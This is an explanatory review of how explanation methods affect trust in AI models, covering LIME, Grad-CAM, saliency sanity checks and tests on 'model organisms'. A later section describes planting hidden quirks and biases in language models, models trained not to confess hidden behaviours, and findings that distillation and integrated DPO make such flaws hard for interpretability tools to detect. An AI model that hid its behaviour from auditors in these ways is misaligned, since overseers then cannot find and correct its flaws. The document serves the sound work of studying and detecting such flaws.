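# How explanation methods affect trust in AI models: what explanations reveal and what people respond to

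## What trust means here and the two questions left open

Many AI models reach their answers through computations too large for anyone to follow. An explanation method takes such a model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model gave its answer, such as a list of influential words, a highlighted patch of a photograph, or a few sentences of reasoning. The field that builds these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its usual justification is that a doctor or loan officer who can see the reasons behind an answer should be able to trust good models and reject bad ones. Whether explanations have that effect, and what about them produces it, is much less settled than this justification suggests.

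*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes an early experiment on how explanations affect trust. The researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to rely on the snow, and on 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After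 they saw the same images with LIME's explanations, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

Since the classifier was bad, a fall from 10 to 3 is the desired result. But the researchers had made it bad on purpose, and they showed no good classifier for comparison. Perhaps the students would have lost as much trust in a good one, because highlighted patches look odd or because being asked the same question twice makes people suspicious. The fact that 25 students named the snow counts against this possibility, since it shows they understood this model. Still, the experiment could not test whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones.

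### Trust, and whether the model deserves it

The word "trust" has several meanings in this literature, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. On its account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. A contract is any spoken or unspoken expectation, for example that a credit score will be correct or that the model will not discriminate by race. Trust requires risk, such as the risk that a loan officer who acts on a wrong score will end up with a defaulted loan. The students in the husky experiment had nothing to lose, so strictly speaking their answers record an opinion of the classifier more than trust in it.

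Trustworthiness is a property of the model, namely its capability to keep the contract. For most work on explanations, the contract is that the model is right, for acceptable reasons, and has no hidden unwanted behaviour. Trust is *warranted* when trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by making the model worse and checking whether trust falls. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so the model she trusts will often be good. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would not fall if the model got worse.

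Distrust is an active expectation that the model will fail or mislead, so someone who has never heard of a model neither trusts nor distrusts it. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) also treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can use a system for its benefits while watching it for harm. Visser, Peters and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies have tested this view.

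Reliance is the act of following or accepting a model's output. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that either can occur without the other. Someone who trusts a model may still do the job herself because the stakes are high, and someone under time pressure may accept an answer without trusting it.

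Many evaluations test whether explanations increase trust, which is a strange goal given these definitions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that trust should follow the system's actual capability, and that higher trust is not desirable in itself. In the husky experiment, the successful outcome was a drop in trust.

Trust in a model also differs from trust in one of its answers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94% on held-out posts, partly by relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always under "Atheism". A person could safely accept many of this model's answers, but nobody should deploy it. Conversely, when an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME traced the error to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought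 this explanation should *increase* trust in the network, because the mistake was reasonable.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. LIME is a standard example, and it works by experiment on the model. It cuts a photograph into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes thousands of altered copies with a random selection of the parts removed. It runs the model f on every copy. Then it fits a much simpler model g, a weighted sum with one weight per part, that predicts f's output from which parts are present. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, the fit minimises the sum over all copies z of

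π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts survived, and π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original input x grows. The constant σ sets how quickly. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read, and those weights are the explanation. They describe the model near one input and may be wrong elsewhere. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the tone is in every patch, and no list of patches will reveal it.

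Example-based explanations show other cases alongside the one being explained. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the nearest case that the model labels the same way and, as a counterfactual, the nearest case that it labels differently. Other counterfactual methods construct the contrasting case, such as the same loan application with an income high enough for the model to approve it.

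Some explanation methods read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

Self-explanations are a language model's written accounts of its own answer, including the reasoning it displays before answering. They are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

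### Faithful, convincing, or informative about the flaw

That last worry is about faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that shaped the output. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. The thesis describes validation as an open problem.

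An explanation can have both properties, either one, or neither. A wrong answer may come with a faithful explanation that reveals the bad reason behind it, or with a convincing one that hides that reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Self-explanations can still be informative, though. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model tested produced self-explanations that helped other models predict its behaviour, improving their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

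Even perfect faithfulness would not be enough, because an explanation can be accurate and easy to follow and still concern an aspect of the model that has no bearing on the contract. A person needs explanations that are sensitive to trustworthiness, meaning that they differ between good models and bad ones.

### The chain from model to explanation to person

A little information theory makes this requirement exact. Write T for the model's trustworthiness, E for the explanation and R for the person's resulting trust. The mutual information I(T;R) measures, in bits, how much one learns about T by observing R. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Now suppose that the person learns about the model only through E. Once E is fixed, T has no further influence on R, so I(T;R|E) = 0. The information that E and R together hold about T can be split in two ways:

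I(T;E) + I(T;R|E) = I(T;R) + I(T;E|R)

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

I(T;R) = I(T;E) − I(T;E|R) ≤ I(T;E)

This is the data-processing inequality. If a method's explanations do not vary with trustworthiness, I(T;E) is zero, and redesigning the display or training the users will not make trust warranted. The subtracted term, I(T;E|R), is the information about trustworthiness that was in the explanation but not reflected in the person's trust.

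Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models are bad and that a method highlights the background for 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Then I(T;E) is about 0.28 bits. If a user draws the conclusion the highlight supports 80% of the time and the opposite conclusion otherwise, I(T;R) is lower, at about 0.10 bits.

A high I(T;R) does not prove that trust is warranted. Mutual information does not depend on the direction of a relationship, so it would also be high if people reliably trusted the worse models. It also does not show why trust and trustworthiness are related. The trust of the user charmed by the interface correlates with trustworthiness because the developer's budget affects both the interface and the model. I(T;R) is evidence of warranted trust only if an experimenter sets T and trust rises with it.

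Guo and colleagues use decision theory to derive a similar ceiling, the score that an ideal decision-maker would get from an explanation. No real decision-maker can beat that score with the same information. In one test they trained two text classifiers, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without, and asked a judge to work out from sparse-autoencoder features which data a model had been trained on. The top three features brought the ideal judge close to the best achievable score, but the actual judge gained 0.02 in accuracy from three features and 0.04 from five. The explanation therefore contained information that the actual judge largely failed to use. That judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the size of the gap may not carry over to people.

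In Schlicker and colleagues' psychological model, people judge a system from cues. How accurate their judgements are depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and on whether people detect and use them. A person may never notice a relevant cue, or may give weight to an irrelevant one, such as a human-like manner, which any system can have regardless of its abilities. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed participants pairs of AI responses, one of objectively higher quality, and asked them to judge how much they trusted the responses before and after explanations were added. Their trust did not always match the responses' quality.

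### What the person already knows

The bound assumed that the explanation was the person's only source. Real people also see the input and the answer, and they know things about the task. Call all of this K. The ceiling then becomes

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;E,K) = I(T;K) + I(T;E|K)

The term I(T;K) is what the person could have worked out without an explanation; 12 of the 27 students suspected that the classifier was relying on snow before they saw one. The term I(T;E|K) is what the explanation adds for this person, and it can exceed I(T;E). For example, a highlight on the lower half of a photograph means little by itself, but someone who can see the photograph and knows that snow is not part of a wolf can tell from the highlight that the classifier is relying on the snow instead of the animal.

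At the other extreme, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived from the model alone cannot help a person recognise the model's errors if that person has no knowledge of the task and already sees the model's prediction. They give the example of an alien sorting texts by topic. A highlight on "basketball" shows the alien that the model links that string to sports, but the alien cannot judge whether it should. The proof assumes that no better prediction can be derived from the model, so the alien can do no better than follow the one it sees.

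People's own knowledge can also mislead them when they judge a model. In one dataset of hotel reviews, models treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of whether a review is fake. Chen and colleagues note that this may be because people inventing a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss the cue as spurious, so a reader might distrust the model for using it even though it works, at least on these reviews.

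Explanations add little when people already know enough to do the task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. People who are neither sure they can solve a problem nor sure they can't may be the most vulnerable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), these participants seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

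### Two questions, and why contests between methods do not answer them

Two questions remain open, one for each link of the chain. The first, about the link from T to E, is which properties of an explanation method make its output differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy models. The second, about the link from E to R, is which characteristics of an explanation lead people to trust or distrust the model.

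Most experiments instead compare one named method with another. LIME heatmaps and nearest-neighbour examples, for instance, differ in content, length, appearance and faithfulness, so if one does better, we can't tell which difference is responsible. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 0.10 and examples by 0.08. Heatmaps that highlighted words *at random* raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. Without the random heatmaps, the study would have looked like a success for feature attribution. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so most of LIME's apparent benefit may have come from something the two kinds of heatmap share, perhaps that highlighting makes people read more closely.

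Such comparisons can also give unstable results. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports two healthcare studies in which participants trusted explanations from a method called Occlusion-1 more than a rival kind, but the format of Occlusion-1 that had this advantage differed between the studies.

The alternative is to vary one property and hold the rest constant. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) comes closer to this by comparing visual, rule-based and verbal explanations for the same kind of task. All three raised participants' stated trust, and their effects did not differ significantly (p = .26, 213 participants), which is weak evidence that format matters little. The result does not show whether the added trust was deserved.

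*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues for using the properties of explanations to link methods to uses. A loan applicant deciding what to change needs a list with no false entries, while a scientist looking for leads can tolerate false entries but not omissions. If researchers knew which properties a use requires, they could check for them by computation before running a user study. Inconsistent terms make this harder, since one paper's "robustness" is another's "stability" or even "fidelity". Subhash and colleagues sort nearly all the computable properties they found into four families: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether quality is even across inputs and groups). None of the four is sensitivity to trustworthiness. Robustness comes closest, but it concerns how an explanation changes when the input changes, and someone choosing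 between a good model and a bad one needs to know how the explanation changes when the model changes.

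## Obtaining models whose trustworthiness is already known

To learn how an explanation changes when the model changes, a researcher needs models that differ in trustworthiness. She also needs to establish how trustworthy each one is without using the explanations under test, or the test will be circular.

Held-out accuracy is the obvious measure for labelling models as trustworthy, but it can favour the worse model. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version of their newsgroup classifier by manually removing many of the features that do not generalise. The original scored higher than the cleaned version on held-out newsgroup posts (94% against 88.6%), but lower on 1,638 separately collected web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%).

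Researchers have mostly used four other ways to obtain models whose trustworthiness is known. They declare some input features illegitimate, plant a spurious cue (a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere), pair a stronger network with a weaker one, or train a model to have a particular flaw. These methods involve quite different ideas of trustworthiness.

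### Declaring some words illegitimate

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, but labelled single answers instead of whole models. They trained several types of classifier to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They then declared a random quarter of the words used as features untrustworthy, as stand-ins for things like leaked data. They labelled a classifier's answer untrustworthy if it changed when all of these words were deleted from the review, and trustworthy otherwise.

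Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. A review contains "excellent" (+3), "hardback" (+1.5) and "slow" (−2), and "hardback" is on the untrustworthy list. The total is 2.5, or 1 without "hardback", so the answer stays positive and counts as trustworthy. If the weights of "excellent" and "hardback" were swapped, deleting "hardback" would leave −0.5, and the answer would count as untrustworthy. The classifier uses "hardback" in both cases, but in the first the other words are enough to keep the total positive without it.

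The experiment replaced human users with a program that had the list of words and used the explanation to decide whether to trust each answer. Its score was F1, 2PR/(P+R), where P is the share of trusted answers that were trustworthy and R is the share of trustworthy answers that it trusted. The ranges below cover four types of classifier on two sets of reviews, with each score averaged over 100 runs.

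| Method | How it chooses up to ten words | When the simulated user distrusts the answer | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a weighted sum to the classifier near this review | The weighted sum gives a different answer without the declared words | 91.8–96.7 |
| Parzen | Takes gradients of a smoothed approximation to the whole classifier | Same as for LIME | 81.7–94.3 |
| Greedy | Deletes the most influential word, repeatedly, until the answer changes | Any declared word appears in the explanation | 45.0–58.1 |
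| Random | Picks words at random | Same as for greedy | 14.2–14.8 |

Much of the large gap between the top and bottom halves of the table comes from the user's rule. Ten words picked at random include at least one declared word about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so a user who rejects any answer whose explanation contains a declared word will reject nearly all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used this harsher rule for greedy and random explanations because those don't give the words weights, but it makes the comparison unfair.

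LIME's lead over Parzen comes from a fairer comparison, because the simulated user treated both methods alike. But the trustworthiness label depends on how the classifier responds when words are removed, which is exactly what LIME fits its weighted sum to predict, so the test is close to a test of faithfulness. It also leaves out whether the classifier's answer is correct, and it assumes the user knows for certain which words are illegitimate.

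### Planting a cue

In another simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped slightly in predicting the class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and no longer helped. They trained pairs of random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, until they had pairs in which the two models' validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and their test accuracy by at least 5%. They treated the model with the higher test accuracy as the trustworthy one.

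This label is much better because it is based on how the model performs and does not assume that using a listed word is bad. Parzen explanations had scored at least 81.7 in the test with declared words, but they did only slightly better than random ones when the simulated user had to pick the better model of a pair. LIME did best, especially with a procedure that chose reviews covering many of the model's important words.

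A planted cue tests for one kind of flaw, and the researcher knows what it looks like. The simulated user automatically marked any artificial feature it saw as untrustworthy, but a real user has to recognise that the feature is a planted cue.

### Pairing a stronger network with a weaker one

*Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a test with human participants. The paper introduced Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that raise a network's score for a given class. The researchers multiplied this map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp pixel-level detail but barely distinguishes between classes, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

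In the Grad-CAM study, researchers compared two image networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. They treated VGG-16 as more reliable because it scored 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20 in mean average precision, a standard measure of classification quality. Using only images that both networks had classified correctly, they showed 54 online workers an explanation from each network and asked which network was more reliable. They coded the answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

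Holding the answer constant was a good idea because it kept workers from simply preferring the network that was right. But AlexNet and VGG-16 also differ in architecture, so heatmaps from one might look cleaner for reasons unrelated to reliability, and a test with only one pair of networks can't rule this out. The results for Guided Backpropagation strengthen this concern. In a separate test, people shown its output correctly identified which of two objects it depicted 44.44% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the same kind of picture led workers to favour the better network, so they may well have been responding to how the pictures looked.

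The classifiers in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and a present-day language model can have flaws that no list of words or overall accuracy score would reveal.

### Training a flaw into a language model

For language models, researchers usually build a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known flaw or quirk so that they can test methods on it. They then treat the model with the quirk as untrustworthy and the same model without it as trustworthy. These labels don't account for flaws that nobody planted, and the approach assumes that a planted flaw is represented inside the model in roughly the same way as a natural one.

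In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained each quirk into two small language models, OLMo and Gemma, with about a billion parameters each.

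Szablewski and colleagues used seven training techniques. Six of them come from three common ways of changing a finished model, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The model can learn from example chats that show the quirk, from synthetic documents such as news articles that take the quirk for granted, or from pairs of responses in which the quirky one is marked as better, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For the seventh, *integrated* DPO, they added the quirk to the data for one stage of OLMo's original training and reran that stage. This is closer to how a model might pick up a quirk by accident.

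The researchers combined seven techniques, three quirks and two base models to make 42 models, and reruns with reordered or regenerated data brought the total to 61. They also made 96 distilled variants, or "students". A student starts as a clean copy of one base model and is trained on the answers of a quirky "teacher" built on the other base model.

A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that mentions them occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on 435 prompts that should trigger it. Nearly all the trained models in the main comparison had rates within six percentage points of the integrated DPO version's rate. The rates for the integrated OLMo models were 31% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 80% for submarines. The researchers also checked that the trained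 models rarely showed the quirk on unrelated prompts (1% at most), and excluded models that revealed the quirk in ordinary output.

They then tried to find the quirks with four techniques for reading a model's internal activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between the quirky model's activations and the original's back into the model as it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.
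- The logit lens translates activations directly into words.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change from layer to layer.

For the oracle and for steering, a language model that did not know the quirk had to guess it from the output. The test was easier for the two lenses because the judge knew what to look for. Sparse autoencoders produced so little signal above the noise that the researchers left them out of the main results.

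Models that behaved almost identically differed greatly in how easily their quirks could be read from their internals. For example, two OLMo models with the submarine quirk mentioned submarines on 80.5% and 75.2% of the trigger prompts. At one late layer, the logit lens gave submarine-related words an average probability of 0.034 in the model trained by integrated DPO and 0.687, about twenty times higher, in the model trained only on example chats.

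For every quirk, models trained with integrated DPO were the hardest or second-hardest to read with the oracle and with steering, though the logit lens was an exception on Italian food. The other rankings varied with the quirk, the base model and the reading technique. Distillation had the largest effect. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. It did so 5.6% of the time in students whose teachers were trained with DPO.

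Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons on OLMo with the oracle to test whether mixing in unrelated data makes quirks harder to find. Mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, whereas in earlier work they cite by Minder and colleagues, it reliably made quirks harder to find. The source of the training data also mattered, since models trained on regenerated submarine data were generally harder to read. Reordering the data made little difference for the cake quirk, the only one for which they checked this.

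A method that finds a planted quirk may be detecting traces of the training rather than the quirk itself. The training data produces both the quirk and some easily detected oddity, and a method can score well by detecting only the oddity. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are hard to interpret because the student is trained on its teacher's ordinary prose, not on the unnatural text used to train the teacher. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. Their models were small and the quirks benign, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to large models with dangerous flaws.

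### What else the training changes

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, repeated part of this evaluation by running the activation oracle and the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo models. They describe their results as qualitatively consistent with the originals, and they agree that the training method affects what a reading technique finds. Szablewski and colleagues saw mostly unpredictable variation, but Wang and colleagues thought some of it might come from collateral damage to the model.

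The damage shows up on a benchmark of chat quality, where the original OLMo scored 5.34 out of 10, the cake model trained on example chats alone scored 5.14, and the one trained on example chats mixed with unrelated data scored 3.85. (Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that the chat data they had mixed in contained many duplicates, which may partly explain the low score.) The cake models trained on synthetic documents chatted normally, but when Wang and colleagues decoded the difference between these models' activations and the original model's on unrelated text, more than a fifth of the resulting words were about the quirk. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also argues for more natural model organisms, and Wang and colleagues credit it with noting that many released ones follow instructions worse than the models they came from.

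Wang and colleagues found that less damaged models showed their quirks more clearly when the logit lens was applied to the quirky model alone, without comparison to the original. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more visible its quirk was (a rank correlation of +0.76). The training method explained most of this correlation, because models trained by DPO both kept more of their abilities and were easier to read with the logit lens.

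That is compatible with the finding that integrated DPO hides quirks well, because the two results come from different ways of reading the models. Quirks trained in with integrated DPO were hard for the oracle and steering to detect when these methods had the original model to compare with. The correlation appeared only for the logit lens without that comparison, where the signal is tiny. In Szablewski and colleagues' measurements on OLMo, the logit lens never put even 0.1% of probability on quirk-related words in that setting. With only 19 models and such a weak signal, the correlation is a reason to measure damage but supports little else.

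Wang and colleagues also built a more realistic set, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make biased medical decisions. One version favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, another prefers aggressive treatment for the young, and a third prefers low doses for Asian patients. DPO again did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons, so they advise against it. They recommend averaging the biased model's weights with the original's:

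W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W_biased

At q = 1 this is the biased model, and at q = 0 it is the original. In one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Lower values recovered more of the original's medical accuracy but eventually made the age bias too weak to count as a bias.

When an AI agent tried to find the bias in 163 of these models, the relation between damage and detection depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-bias models that kept more medical accuracy (correlation +0.49), but less in gender-bias models that kept more chat quality (−0.40).

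### What to check before using a test set

The flaw has to be present and about equally strong in the models under comparison, which can't be assumed. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, trained not to confess them when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower confidence bound on its lead over an unmodified model had to exceed 20 points. Only seven passed. If an explanation method finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak or absent.

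The cake and Italian food quirks would also fail the 50% criterion, which seems too strict if the aim is to catch subtle flaws. Matching the strength of flaws across models matters more than making them strong. Ideally, a set would include each flaw at several matched strengths, which Szablewski and colleagues did not do. The rates also depend on the measurement method. Wang and colleagues measured about 71% for two of the cake models, while Szablewski and colleagues had measured under 35% for every OLMo cake model.

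Equally strong flaws can differ in how easy they are to find, because some are simpler than others. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem with Pando, a suite of models that each follow a hidden decision rule. More capable models seemed easier to investigate, but the pattern was just as strong for an agent that saw only ten example decisions and never interacted with the model. Simple rules turned out to be easier to guess, and training them into a model did less damage to it.

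The models need to be trained in several ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al.) recommends, at a minimum, varying the training objective, the data mixture and the base model, and including students of DPO-trained teachers as hard cases that take few resources to produce. A method that does well across all of these models is less likely to be detecting traces of one training method.

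The set of test models should include sound ones because methods raise false alarms. Even the unmodified OLMo mentions submarines on 21% of military prompts. Szablewski and colleagues checked the oracle's readings of the Italian food models for submarines and got apparent hits up to 6.4% of the time, nearly all from one prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. The best control is a model that went through the same training without the flaw, since otherwise a method can succeed by detecting fine-tuning rather than the flaw.

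Finally, some of the models should have flaws that arose naturally. *Grad-CAM* includes a good example, a network trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. In those pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network learned to go by face and hairstyle. It scored 82% on a more balanced test. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, and the retrained network scored 90%. The flawed and repaired models share an architecture, so they make a much cleaner pair than AlexNet and VGG-16.

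The researchers discovered this flaw by looking at Grad-CAM heatmaps. Using it to evaluate Grad-CAM would be circular if the heatmaps were the only evidence, but the network's mistakes on female doctors and male nurses confirm the flaw independently. Selection is a harder problem, because natural flaws get into a test set only after somebody has found them. The set will therefore contain few flaws that existing methods miss.

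## Checking that an explanation depends on the model at all

A trained network and a copy of it with random weights differ in trustworthiness about as much as two models can, and the copy is easy to make. If a method gives the same explanations for both, those explanations contain no information about what the trained network learned, so they can't help anyone tell a good model from a bad one with the same architecture.

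### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea. They applied it to feature attribution methods for images, which produce heatmaps (also called saliency maps) of the pixels that mattered. The test has four steps:

1. Produce a heatmap for a trained network's answer to one image.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and produce the heatmap again for the same image.
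3. Randomise the next layer down as well, then the next, until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

One of their similarity measures is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two rankings of the same n features, using the difference d between each feature's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the trained model's explanation ranks four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and the randomised model's explanation ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0 and 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. This is a warning sign, because erasing everything the model had learned only swapped the top two features. It isn't proof, because two unrelated rankings of four features will correlate at 0.8 or more one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). A real test therefore needs many features and many images.

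Grad-CAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM includes Guided Backpropagation.

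These heatmaps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. But Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that doesn't use a model.

The online workers who compared AlexNet with VGG-16 saw heatmaps from the two methods that failed here, which strengthens the suspicion that the workers were responding to differences between the two architectures.

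Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Integrated Gradients does something similar, but averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Changing the network doesn't change the pixel values, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation.

When the signs of the scores were included, the rank correlation for both methods fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Changing even one sign can greatly affect this correlation. For example, if one explanation scores four features 4, 3, 2, 1 and another scores them −4, 3, 2, 1, the rank correlation is 1 ignoring the signs and −0.2 with them. Whether a user could see the change would therefore depend on whether the display used different colours for positive and negative scores.

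Adebayo and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The networks trained on shuffled labels classify their training images accurately but do no better than chance on new ones. Gradient heatmaps differed substantially between the two groups. With shuffled labels, however, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also thought that an analyst who saw only the Integrated Gradients heatmaps from such a network could conceivably mistake them for legitimate ones.

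### The dispute over ranking methods

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that explanations should depend on a model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when those weights are randomised. They point out that Guided Backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test but beats the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on a common test of faithfulness. That test blurs the regions a method scores highest and records how far the model's class score falls.

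They trace part of this conflict to the similarity measures. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the test flatters methods that use them.

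Randomising a model from the top layers down causes a different problem, because the lower layers work as before until they are randomised too. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful heatmap has to leave the lake blank both before and after the top layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and one group's activations are at least ten times the other's, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making both groups' contributions positive and the weaker group's contribution larger, according to a theorem in Binder and colleagues' paper.

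Some architectures make this worse. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet and found that its class scores still correlated with the original ones. Since the network still behaved partly as before, a faithful explanation should also stay partly the same. A method could do better on the test only by being less faithful.

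According to Binder and colleagues, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that some methods fail sanity checks because of the task researchers test them on, not because they ignore the model.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's explanations but can't rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it so that it could. (Two of them, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique.)

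The "smooth" version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as the critique predicts, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains little of the gap, or averaging leaves most of the noise in place.

Their "efficient" version drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and calculates

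q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

where H is the entropy of a histogram of the heatmap's scores, a measure of how spread out they are. A random network should produce a more disordered heatmap, so q should be positive. On this version Guided Backpropagation moved *above* the gradient methods, reversing the original ranking. All ten methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing the pass/fail test. But no method was best across the board, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, a noise-averaged gradient, ranked slightly below random scores.

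The entropy measure has a serious weakness for judging trustworthiness, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the highlight moved from the wolf to the snow but kept the same mix of high and low scores, q would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74, a small improvement.

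After this dispute, the randomisation test is still useful only as a pass/fail check. A careful version would randomise every layer, keep the signs of the scores, and include a second properly trained copy of the network as a control for noise. If heatmaps from the two trained networks differ as much as heatmaps from a trained network and a randomised one, a user can learn very little from the differences.

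### Changing the model gradually

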